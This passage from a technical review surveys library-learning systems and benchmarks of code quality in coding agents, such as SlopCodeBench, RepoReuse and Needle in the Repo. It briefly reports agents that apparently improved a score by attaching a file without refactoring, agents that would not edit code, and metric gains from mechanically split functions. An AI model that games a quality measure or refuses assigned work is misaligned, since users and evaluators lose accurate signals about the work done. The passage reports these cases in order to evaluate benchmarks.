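    return 3 + a * b

lambda x: fn0(2 + 4, 2)
lambda xs: [fn0(4, 3 + x) for x in xs]
lambda x: 2 * fn0(x, 2 + 1)
```

Each call replaces three symbols (`3`, `+` and `*`) with one, so the three calls save six symbols. The body of `fn0` uses five, so the net saving is one symbol before counting the header. By Stitch's measure, `fn0` is the best possible part for these programs.

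The example is artificial, but it shows that the score doesn't measure whether the shared code means anything. If 3 were a fixed delivery charge, `a` a price and `b` a quantity, `fn0` would compute the cost of an order and be well worth naming. If the three programs were unrelated, the shared code would be a coincidence, but the score would be the same. Bowers and colleagues also judged the quality of Stitch's libraries by compression, so their results establish that Stitch finds compact libraries faster, but not whether the parts are good ones.

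### What names add

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, combined Stitch with language models. In their system, LILO, a language model proposes solutions alongside a conventional search, Stitch extracts shared parts, and a language model then gives each part a name and a description. In a set of string-editing tasks, for example, Stitch extracted this expression and labelled it `fn_42`:

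```lisp
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

Given some examples of how one part was used, the model named it `vowel_regex` and described it as matching any vowel. Later parts used it, including one that replaces a consonant at the start of a word and represents a consonant as `not vowel_regex`.

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on string editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing. These are the average percentages of test tasks solved over three runs:

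| System | String editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, using task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with unnamed parts | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named parts | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (named parts and search) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

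Giving the language model a library of unnamed parts made it worse on all three kinds of task. Naming the parts recovered some of the loss in string editing and scenes, but none in drawing. Even with names, the model did no better than it had without a library.

The full LILO system came first in every column, but the fair test of its library is against the same model and search without one. LILO led that version by less than one percentage point on two kinds of task and by 11 points on drawing, where its results had a standard deviation of 22 points across the three runs. These results are weak evidence that the library helped the language model.

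The libraries were much more useful to a search without a language model. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran such a search with it. Compared with using only the starting operations, LILO's library raised the share of tasks solved from 22.0% to 64.3% for string editing, from 29.1% to 92.6% for scenes and from 0.9% to 41.1% for drawing. The libraries probably help this search more because it has to assemble the vowel expression symbol by symbol, while a language model can use what it learned about vowels in training.

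The naming step also made mistakes. The model named two polygon-drawing functions for how they work, moving and rotating in a loop, rather than for what they draw. It also wrongly described one of them as doubling a length. The model names parts one at a time, with its earlier names as input, so an error can carry over into the next description.

### Extracting theorems and tactics from proofs

*REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extracts theorems from proofs in Metamath, a proof system in which every step is a substitution. The method learns from human choices, without compressing the proofs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues took a proof that cites a theorem, replaced the citation with the theorem's own proof, and trained a neural network to mark the inserted steps. On theorems that had not been targets in training, the network marked exactly the right steps 19.6% of the time.

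By comparison, only 1.7% of the 1,923 most frequent fragments in the expanded proofs were theorems that people had put in the library. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that frequency is a poor guide to what mathematicians choose to name.

The network also proposed 1,923 valid theorems that the library lacked, and Zhou and colleagues rewrote the library to use them wherever they applied. Almost two-thirds were never used. Sixteen of the new theorems came from the library's original proofs and were used an average of 733.5 times each, but one theorem accounts for 8,594 of their 11,736 uses. Altogether, the new theorems removed about 400,000 nodes from the library's proof trees. Ten of them, most with fewer than ten nodes each, produced more than 78% of that saving.

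Zhou and colleagues then trained an automated prover on the rewritten library. It proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, compared with 557 when trained on the original library and 566 when trained with theorems from a compression method. The new theorems appeared in 31% of the successful proofs. These proofs used 141 different new theorems, many more than the ten that saved most of the space.

*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents TacMiner, a tool that looks for reusable tactics instead of theorems in proofs written for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Two Rocq proofs can follow the same strategy with the steps in a different order and different names for the intermediate facts, so comparing their text can miss the repetition. TacMiner turns each proof into a tactic dependence graph, which has a node for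 each use of a tactic and an arrow wherever one tactic works on a goal or fact that another produced. It searches for subgraphs that recur across proofs and can stand alone as valid tactics. It then adds the tactic that shortens the collection most, rewrites the proofs with it and searches again.

Xin and colleagues illustrate this with two tactics extracted from a pair of proofs in CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. Here is the first:

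```coq
Ltac simplRewrite H := red in H; rewrite H.
```

It unfolds the fact `H` by one step and uses it to rewrite the goal. Somebody who had never seen the original proofs could understand that and find a use for it. The second splits the proof into two cases, unfolds a definition in one and leaves the other to automation:

```coq
Ltac destructUnfold n H := destruct n; [unfold H; intros | auto].
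```

It is hard to say what this tactic achieves except by listing its steps. TacMiner still picks it before the first tactic, because it shortens the two proofs by 20% rather than 10%.

For the main test, Xin and colleagues took more than 800 proofs on 14 topics, learned tactics from 65% of them and applied those tactics to the rest. TacMiner made the unseen proofs 26% shorter, while the baseline made them 9% shorter. The baseline was a reimplementation of an earlier method called Peano, which compares tactics in their written order.

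Xin and colleagues also gave the tactics to Copra, a prover that uses a language model. They tested it on 50 theorems on which Copra had made partial progress and to which at least one TacMiner tactic was known to apply. Copra proved 11 with Rocq's built-in tactics, 18 with Peano's tactics added and 30 with TacMiner's. The result shows that a suitable tactic can help a great deal, but it doesn't show how often a learned tactic will be suitable.

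### Libraries that the system never reuses

Solving more problems does not prove that a system is reusing its library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked directly for reuse in two systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy. One was LEGO-Prover, which uses a language model to build a library of lemmas in the proof assistant Isabelle while solving contest problems. Its library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs of successful attempts, the part of the system that writes proofs received 1,233 of them. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two.

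The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions while answering mathematics questions. After 3,201 questions it had kept 15 functions. It later reused two of them in correct answers, three times in total. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then replaced the attempts that used the library of saved functions with attempts that didn't. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two of them, and fell slightly in the fourth. They attribute TroVE's original gains to making many attempts and taking the most common answer.

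LEGO-Prover might still have used its lemmas as examples to imitate. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, using newer language models and measuring how much of each lemma appeared in a finished proof. Single proofs did contain parts of lemmas that the system had retrieved. But a retrieved lemma was no more likely to have parts appear in two different proofs than a lemma the system had never retrieved.

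In the same study, with GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, and a simpler method without a library solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing. With equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini on the full set of problems, also with equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler method 35.9%.

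Neither system chooses parts by how much they shorten existing solutions, so these results do not directly refute compression. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas that a language model predicts might help, whereas selecting by description length would exclude most lemmas used only once. The problems may also have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions are too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what they have in common. The results do show that a system can build a large library and become more accurate while reusing almost nothing, so a claim that a system reuses parts needs a count of how often it does.

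### Turning a collection of programs into a shared library

DreamCoder and Stitch work on short programs in small specialised languages. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary Python. In its benchmark, MiniCode, a system receives several separate programs and must write one shared library, plus versions of the programs that use the library and still pass their tests.

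Their method, Librarian, groups similar programs in threes and has a language model write eight candidate refactorings of each group. It discards any that pass fewer tests than the original and keeps the one with the lowest score:

−log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library)

Here p is the probability that a second language model assigns to the text. This score favors predictable code, so a cryptic one-liner can score worse than a longer, conventional version. Kovačič and colleagues chose it because counting tokens would reward golfing, which means making code as short as possible even if it becomes hard to read.

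On collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian reduced the score by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points to 90.7%. Libraries had about ten functions on average, each called about five times, but 38% of the functions were called only once. Compression does not justify including these single-use functions, but they can be included alongside more useful ones because Librarian selects whole refactorings.

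Coding agents did less well on the contest programs. The best one tested, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, reduced the score by 23%. On collections of larger programs, which language models had written as variations on a shared theme, the agents made the score worse every time, and small collections ended at 1.9 to 9.1 times their original score. In one kind of failure, Claude Code wrote a library and imported it, then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them. The models date from the first half of 2025, so these failures may not be typical of current agents. Kovačič and colleagues did not run Librarian's full procedure on these collections.

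The detailed results also suggest that an improvement of a tenth or so in the score may not reflect any refactoring. In all eight contest collections for which Kovačič and colleagues list results, OpenAI's codex-mini added 230 to 234 tokens and left the cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of decision points plus one) and the share of tests passed unchanged, yet the score improved by 12 to 15%. The agent seems to have attached a small file and left the programs alone, and Kovačič and colleagues do mention agents that would not edit the code. Perhaps the second language model predicts a program more easily when related text comes before it. Librarian's 47% improvement is well beyond this range.

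Kovačič and colleagues compared their score with token count and cyclomatic complexity by using each to select refactorings for six collections. Only selecting by their score lowered all three measures.

They then asked four people to choose between two refactorings in each of 19 pairs. The score matched the judges' choices best, and token count was also a reasonable guide. All four judges were authors of the paper, although they did not know the scores. They were told to give the most weight to whether functions were reusable and not too specific. The pairs also included the refactorings with the highest and lowest scores, which were easy to separate by this score but not necessarily by the other two measures. The study supports using the score to choose between very different versions, but provides little evidence that it can choose between similar ones.

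Librarian used the score to reject some libraries with overly specialized functions. One contained `build_max_beauty_perm`, which is most of the solution to a single contest problem moved into a function. The version that Librarian kept had small operations on bits and search trees. In another pair, it chose a library with a general `dijkstra` function for shortest paths over one that also had a `dijkstra_special`.

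### When a compressive part is worth keeping

Compression is good at finding general operations that recur with different inputs, such as `filter`, `map`, drawing a polygon or finding a shortest path. People had already named all of these, which suggests that the method works but also means that its clearest successes are rediscoveries. In a library that people have maintained for years, like Metamath's, most of the remaining savings come from small bookkeeping steps. Compression should find more in machine-written collections that nobody has refactored. Aryal's measurements suggest this too, since the proofs in OpenAI's library leave much more of the available saving unused than mathlib's do.

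A part can compress well without meaning anything when the repetition is accidental, as it may be with `fn0`, or when the part is just a series of steps that often occur together, as with `destructUnfold`. Asking for a description that doesn't list the steps would reveal both problems. A language model can draft that description, but LILO's polygon functions show that it can describe a good part poorly.

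Compression also misses parts that deserve a name for other reasons, such as the storage module in Parnas's index program. Finished programs don't record which decisions are likely to change, so searching them for shared structure won't find such a module. Xin and colleagues expect people to specialise, merge and rewrite the tactics that TacMiner suggests, which is a sensible way to treat the output of all these systems.

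## Benchmarks that measure duplication, complexity and reuse in agents' code

Library-learning systems look for shared parts in existing programs. Coding agents are language models that can read and edit files and often run commands. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure whether these agents create and use shared parts as they write code. SlopCodeBench tracks how complexity and repetition build up as an agent extends its own program. RepoReuse counts how often an agent calls existing functions, and Needle in the Repo tests particular design decisions.

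### How SlopCodeBench scores a program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) divides 36 programming problems into 196 checkpoints, each with its own specification. An agent writes a program to meet a problem's first specification, then extends that program to meet each later one. Every checkpoint starts a new session, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading its code. The specifications describe behaviour that a user can observe, such as command-line options and output, and leave the choice of functions and files to the agent. The agent cannot see the tests.

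One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers exact text and text patterns in Python files. The next four add, in order, JavaScript and C++, patterns that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that ties its first version to Python has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues score each version of a program for erosion, which is the share of its complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. The calculation starts by giving every function a mass:

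mass = CC × √SLOC

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Erosion is then

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Here is a program with three functions:

| Function | CC | SLOC | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
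| C | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only B has a complexity above 10, so the erosion is 72/97, or 0.74.

Suppose someone splits B in the middle into two 18-line functions, with complexities of 6 and 7. No function is above 10 any more, so the erosion is 0, and the total mass also falls, from 97 to about 80. But the program still makes the same decisions in the same order, and a reader has one more function header to learn. If the second half needs most of the first half's variables as inputs, the new version is harder to follow.

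A good split gets the same score as this mechanical one. The score also jumps at the threshold, because removing two decisions from B would bring its complexity to 10 and the erosion to 0 without any split. Orlanski and colleagues also tried thresholds of 8 and 12, and with both, erosion barely predicted whether the next checkpoint would pass. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code? (2026)* likewise finds that complexity and verbosity do not fully explain later failures.

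The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that either repeat the structure of other lines (clones) or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code:

verbosity = (lines that are clones or match a pattern) / (all lines)

Orlanski and colleagues took the patterns from agents' code, common programming advice and complaints on social media. They count a variable as waste if the program uses it only once. This rule is debatable, since mathlib's reviewers accept many claims that are used only once. Verbosity is a share, so an agent can also lower it by adding lines that match no pattern.

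### What happens as agents extend their own programs

In the May 2026 version of the paper, Orlanski and colleagues report results for 15 models with a plain prompt telling the agent to solve the specification. No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every current and earlier test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if only the new tests count.

Between the first and last checkpoint, erosion rose in 77% of runs through a problem and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

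In a problem about managing computing resources, the `main` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read command-line options. The last version reads seven options by hand, with two branches for each, because a user can type either `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. In simplified form, the branches look like this:

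```python
if tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The code repeats this pattern seven times, changing only the name of the option. One helper could read any of the options, and the standard library already contained such a helper. Both scores should reflect this fault, since the repetition also makes `main` so complex.

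Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* gives an example of duplicated code from an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function, `parse_literal`, to read numbers in a description of an electronic circuit. At the next checkpoint, the code also had to accept the symbol X, for an unknown value, and the model wrote a 75-line near-copy called `parse_3val_literal`. It then added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining checkpoints without merging the two functions.

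Orlanski suggests a single function with an option to allow X. But the two functions return different things, and Metz's wrong abstractions begin with an on/off option. It would probably be better for `parse_literal` to call the newer function and raise an error if the result contains an unknown value. This would leave one copy of the difficult code and two simple interfaces.

### The comparison with human repositories

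To find out whether these scores are unusual, Orlanski and colleagues computed them for 473 open-source Python projects. They measured each project's latest version and up to 30 earlier versions sampled from its history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
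| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The average agent program is much more verbose than most of the projects, and only 18 of the 473 exceed it. Verbosity rises about as often in the projects as in agent programs, so it is normal for software to grow more verbose, whoever writes it.

The growth rates for agents and humans are hard to compare because their steps differ. An agent's step adds one set of features to a small program, while a human step covers everything that changed between two sampled versions of a project, which could be a single edit or years of work. The agents also wrote new programs to a specification, whereas people had maintained many of the human projects for years. A fairer test would have programmers work through the same 36 problems.

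The human scores also cast doubt on the measures. Mean erosion is 0.33 for projects with under 100 GitHub stars (roughly, user bookmarks) and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000. The widely used scientific libraries scikit-learn and SciPy have erosion of 0.41 and 0.44. Popular libraries may be no better organised than hobby projects, but numerical algorithms may also need some complex functions, and the libraries' maintainers may have good reasons for not splitting them up.

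Verbosity has a similar problem with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which scores 0.45, about the same as an average agent program. Orlanski and colleagues attribute the score to the library's separate implementation of each model family. This duplication lets a developer change one model without risking the others, but the score does not distinguish it from the copying in `parse_3val_literal`.

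### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark. These were some of its scores on 21 November 2026, where effort is a setting for how much a model reasons:

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
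| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GLM 5.3 | extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The list did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Verbosity has clearly improved since the spring, and GPT-6 Astra's best score is below the human average of 0.19. Erosion has not improved in the same way. Every model in the table is well above the human average of 0.34, and some of the newest have higher erosion than GPT-5.5. More effort lowers both scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

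Small differences between models scored at different times mean little, because the number of rules for wasteful code has grown from 137 to 205. The leaderboard's breakdown of verbosity is also unusable. For GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort, it lists the share of lines matching a rule as 0.83 and verbosity as 0.16, but by the page's definition that share cannot be larger than verbosity.

The lowest erosion on the leaderboard is 0.28, for GPT-5.4. That row matches one of the paper's runs, in which Orlanski and colleagues asked the model for cleaner code.

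### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tested two such prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt tells the agent to keep code clean and avoid a list of faults, including functions that do nearly everything, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers, single-use variables and too many helpers. The "plan-first" prompt tells it to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
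|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

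Both prompts gave cleaner code from the start. Verbosity fell by up to about a third, in line with the paper's abstract, but the table shows erosion falling by as much as 57%. GPT-5.5 with the anti-slop prompt had much lower erosion than any newer model in the November table. Quality then usually declined at about the same rate as without the prompts. However, GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, contrary to the abstract's claim that the prompts did not affect the rate of decline.

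The share of checkpoints passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Most of the anti-slop drop comes from GPT-5.5, which passed 29 checkpoints with the plain prompt and 18 with the anti-slop one. These counts are volatile because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint of a problem fail. When only the new tests at each checkpoint are counted, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with either prompt than with the plain one. The results suggest that the prompts reduce correctness somewhat, but only one run is listed for each model and prompt.

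A vague request for quality may also produce mostly superficial edits. *From Cosmetic to Structural (2026)* reports that when the prompt was only to "improve maintainability", 41 to 57% of an agent's refactoring operations renamed variables, and fewer than half of the runs improved the code-quality score. When a tool identified specific problems and their locations, the agent extracted many more functions, though such structural changes also broke more code.

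Repeating the request has limited value. *Your Wish Is My Commit (2026)* studied OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with five models. The first pass brought most of the improvement in complexity and other signs of poor structure. On later passes, the agents kept editing, which added code and made classes more dependent on one another without a matching gain in quality.

### Feedback on complexity, and how agents satisfy it

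*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) measured an agent's code after every edit and gave the agent a list of the functions it had just changed whose cyclomatic complexity was above 6. This feedback can identify a function that became too complex during the session, which a prompt at the start cannot do. The experiment used 35 SlopCodeBench problems and four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Control agents got the same instructions just as often, but without the measurements.

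When agents received the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. In the control condition, the final average ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. Repeated feedback can therefore stop the rise in erosion that followed Orlanski and colleagues' prompts.

Most of the improvement came from splitting functions, as in the worked example above. In the finished programs from both conditions, Chapados and colleagues put eligible functions that were used only once back into the code that called them. After that, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. But the feedback also reduced total branching by 14 to 21% for these models and lowered the verbosity of their code, so some of the code became simpler.

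Inlining every single-use function also removes the useful ones. In da Costa and colleagues' experiment with beginners, a well-named factorial method saved readers time even though it only moved code. Chapados and colleagues' check shows that erosion can fall almost to zero mainly through extraction, but someone would have to read the extracted functions to tell whether they were useful parts or arbitrary pieces.

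The feedback had no detectable effect on correctness for any single model. With feedback on both complexity and test coverage, the pooled estimate on SlopCodeBench was a loss of 1.7 percentage points, with an interval from a 3.6-point loss to a 0.1-point gain. A second statistical analysis did detect a small loss. In the control condition, the reminder in the prompt lowered Haiku's erosion by 0.38 without any measurements. Adding the measurements lowered it by only another 0.05.

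A more basic question is whether concentrated complexity is bad. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same sequence of 60 changes to two versions of a web application. Each new business rule became another statement in an existing function in one version, and a new function in a chain in the other, which used the OfficeFloor framework. Sagenschneider tried five working conditions, including a request for well-structured code and review by a second agent, and ran each ten times.

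The total complexity of the finished programs differed by only 7 to 20% across the ten combinations, depending on the measure, but the distribution of that complexity varied much more. If that holds generally, a low erosion score mostly indicates that an agent has spread complexity out. The codebase with more concentrated complexity did better on all three of Sagenschneider's outcome measures (comprehension, cost and time). These results come from one application and one model, but they are a reason not to treat lower erosion as better without other evidence.

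### Reusing functions that already exist

Erosion and verbosity describe the code an agent produces, but not whether it could have reused existing code instead. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark in which every task has known opportunities for reuse. It has 75 chains of five tasks each, set in five established Python libraries. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked related functions in a library, then wrote a task and a reference solution that calls them. From the second task in each chain, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier tasks.

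The agent sees a description of the required behaviour, and nothing in it names the library functions that would help. Its own code stays in the library from one turn to the next. Ma and colleagues compare the agent's solution with the reference solution using these measures:

- Reuse is the share of the existing functions called by the reference solution that the agent's solution also calls. They calculate it separately for the library's functions and the agent's own earlier ones.
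- Recall is the share of those functions whose code the agent opened during the current turn. Displaying one line of a function is enough.
- The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains in which the agent has reimplemented at least one of those functions so far. A function counts as reimplemented if the new code does not call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that it calls, leaving out Python's built-in ones. Functions that call fewer than three others do not count.

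For example, if the reference solution calls two library functions and two of the agent's own, and the agent calls one of each, both reuse rates are 50%.

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two different sets of tools for reading and editing code. These are the averages over the eight combinations:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
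|---|---|---|
| Recall of library functions | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Reuse of library functions | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Reuse of the agent's own functions | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

By the fifth turn, the agents read far less of the library but called almost as many of its functions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents copied calls from code they had written earlier. Copying saves time, but an agent that calls a function without reading it may miss a condition on its use.

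The share of chains with a duplicate can only rise, because a chain stays in the count once it has one. If 13.8% of the remaining chains gained their first duplicate at every turn, 52% would have one after five turns, which is close to the actual result. So the result shows duplication accumulating steadily, with no sign that agents duplicate more as the turns go on. The measure may also miss some copies, since an agent that rewrites a function from scratch may not call the same functions inside it.

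### Why agents bypass functions they have read

Missing information is a poor explanation for the decline in self-reuse. In every combination, the agents opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written. The task description also listed the name, inputs and behaviour of each function and encouraged the agent to reuse it.

Ma and colleagues tested the explanation further by changing what Qwen3.7-plus learned about its earlier work. The code itself stayed in the library in all three conditions:

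| Information about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Duplicated chains, average over turns | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 65.1% | 30.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 46.7% | 30.4% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 70.7% | 27.7% |

The complete source did not help at all, and by the fifth turn 94.7% of the chains in that condition contained a duplicate. If the agent had only lacked information, the source should have helped at least as much as the list of interfaces. Perhaps the agent imitates source code it sees in the prompt, but treats the same functions as things to call when it sees only their interfaces.

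The list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the encouragement could explain the difference. Either way, how readily the agent builds on existing code matters more here than whether it has access to that code, and a short note in the prompt can change this. The drawback is that, with the list, the agent opened 13.5 files per turn instead of 27.7, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

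One chain used seaborn, a library for drawing charts. At the fourth turn, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from its values. The next task was to summarise centred values by category. The agent read its earlier function, then wrote 262 lines that handled the grouping and centring again and passed all ten tests. The reference solution, which also passes all ten, calls the function and takes 68 lines.

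Part of the reason may be that the task required the earlier function to return plain tuples instead of a table, so a caller has to unpack them before calculating further. An experienced programmer might have moved the centring step into a helper that both functions could use. RepoReuse would count that as a failure to reuse `center_within_groups`, because it compares the code's calls with those in one reference solution.

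A reuse rate of 100% is therefore not always the right target. The agents fully solved between 28% and 72% of the tasks, depending on the combination, so some of the functions they did not reuse were wrong. But different designs and faulty functions can hardly explain why a list of interfaces more than doubled self-reuse.

### Structural checks in Needle in the Repo

Zhu and colleagues took a more direct approach in Needle in the Repo, the benchmark in which 64 of 483 outcomes passed every test but failed a check on structure. Altogether 239 outcomes passed the tests, so the structural check rejected 27% of the code that worked. Each of the 21 small C++ tasks puts pressure on one aspect of design. These are the nine pressures and the share of attempts that passed both the tests and the structural check in March 2026:

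| Pressure | What a good solution does | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 48% |
| Reuse | Uses logic that the repository already has | 32% |
| Responsibility | Keeps separate jobs in separate parts | 15% |
| Extension | Adds behaviour without piling up special cases | 41% |
| Interfaces | Keeps interfaces narrow and lets implementations be swapped | 26% |
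| Dependencies | Relies only on the modules it needs | 4% |
| Testability | Avoids hidden use of the clock or random numbers | 45% |
| State | Gives changing data a clear owner and lifetime | 59% |
| Side effects | Keeps logging and similar actions out of the core logic | 48% |

Each pressure has only two or three tasks, so the ranking is rough. The difference between the pass rates for single changes (53.5%) and sequences of changes (20.6%) is more reliable. The best systems, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, passed 12 of the 21 tasks. All these rates probably understate what agents can do in practice, because Zhu and colleagues let them read the repository but not compile or run anything, and 8.7% of the outcomes did not compile.

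In the task about adding numbers, the agent had to support integers first, then two kinds of decimal number, then larger integers. The solution that 17 of the 23 configurations chose looks like this, followed by the one that passes the check:

```cpp
// separate definitions, called overloads
int       add(int a, int b)             { return a + b; }
float     add(float a, float b)         { return a + b; }
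double    add(double a, double b)       { return a + b; }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }

// one generic definition, called a template
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The check looks for a generic definition and allows at most one overload for a specific type. Zhu and colleagues argue that overloads need another edit for every new type, while the template needs none. Since the task had already added types in three steps, it was reasonable to expect more. (One of the paper's tables gives 13 configurations instead of 17, but its counts add up to 32 structural failures, not the 64 that the paper reports.)

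The overloads are still a defensible choice. They show which types the function supports, whereas the template also accepts text and joins it together. The two versions can also give different answers. C++ has a small integer type, `short`, whose largest value is normally 32,767. If a program adds two `short` values of 30,000, the overloads convert them to `int` and return 60,000. The template has to return a `short`, so the result wraps around to −5,536. The duplication is four one-line definitions that are unlikely to change. A reviewer could prefer either version, so this task is weak evidence of poor design by the 17 configurations that failed it.

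Other checks search the solution's text for particular names or functions. In one task, the agent must add a short way to write filters, such as `status=open`, to a program that already has code for validating filters. A good solution passes the new form to the existing code. The check looks for signs of a second validator, including `std::stoi`, a standard C++ function that turns text into a number. An agent could call `std::stoi` for a good reason and fail the check, or write its own number parser without that function and pass this part of it.

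In another task, a sorting step should receive a narrow view of some data instead of the whole collection. The check looks for a new type named like the existing ones, such as `SortView`. Six configurations passed the tests without adding such a type. Zhu and colleagues say that departing from this pattern is more than a matter of taste because it is part of how the repository handles extensions. That is fair if the pattern is clear from the code, but a solution that uses an equally narrow standard type might fail the check because of the type's name.

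Zhu and colleagues reduced these risks by trying each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses during development, though this protects only the designs they thought of. In the most convincing check, one module should hand over data and another should validate and complete it. Fifteen configurations passed the tests but put some of the receiving module's work in the function that hands over the data. That mixes two jobs whatever the function is called, and a later change to the validation rules would require editing both modules.

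## Studies of AI-written code in real repositories

In a real project, people decide what to ask an agent for, and they can edit or reject the result before it reaches the repository. A benchmark score, by contrast, counts everything the agent writes. Repository code is the work of people and tools together, so it is more realistic evidence than a benchmark score but harder to interpret.

### Agents' pull requests

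A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests by AI agents with those by people in popular Python projects. The study applied ordinary measures to 3,858 pull requests, but ran its redundancy test on only 617 because that test needs much more computing. All 617 came from crewAI, a framework for building AI agents.

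Agents and people differed little on the ordinary measures of size and complexity. Agents added an average of 23.8 lines to each file they changed, and people added 23.0. Added complexity reached the high-risk level, a score of 10 or more, in 5 of the 12,189 files changed by agents and 6 of the 10,112 changed by people.

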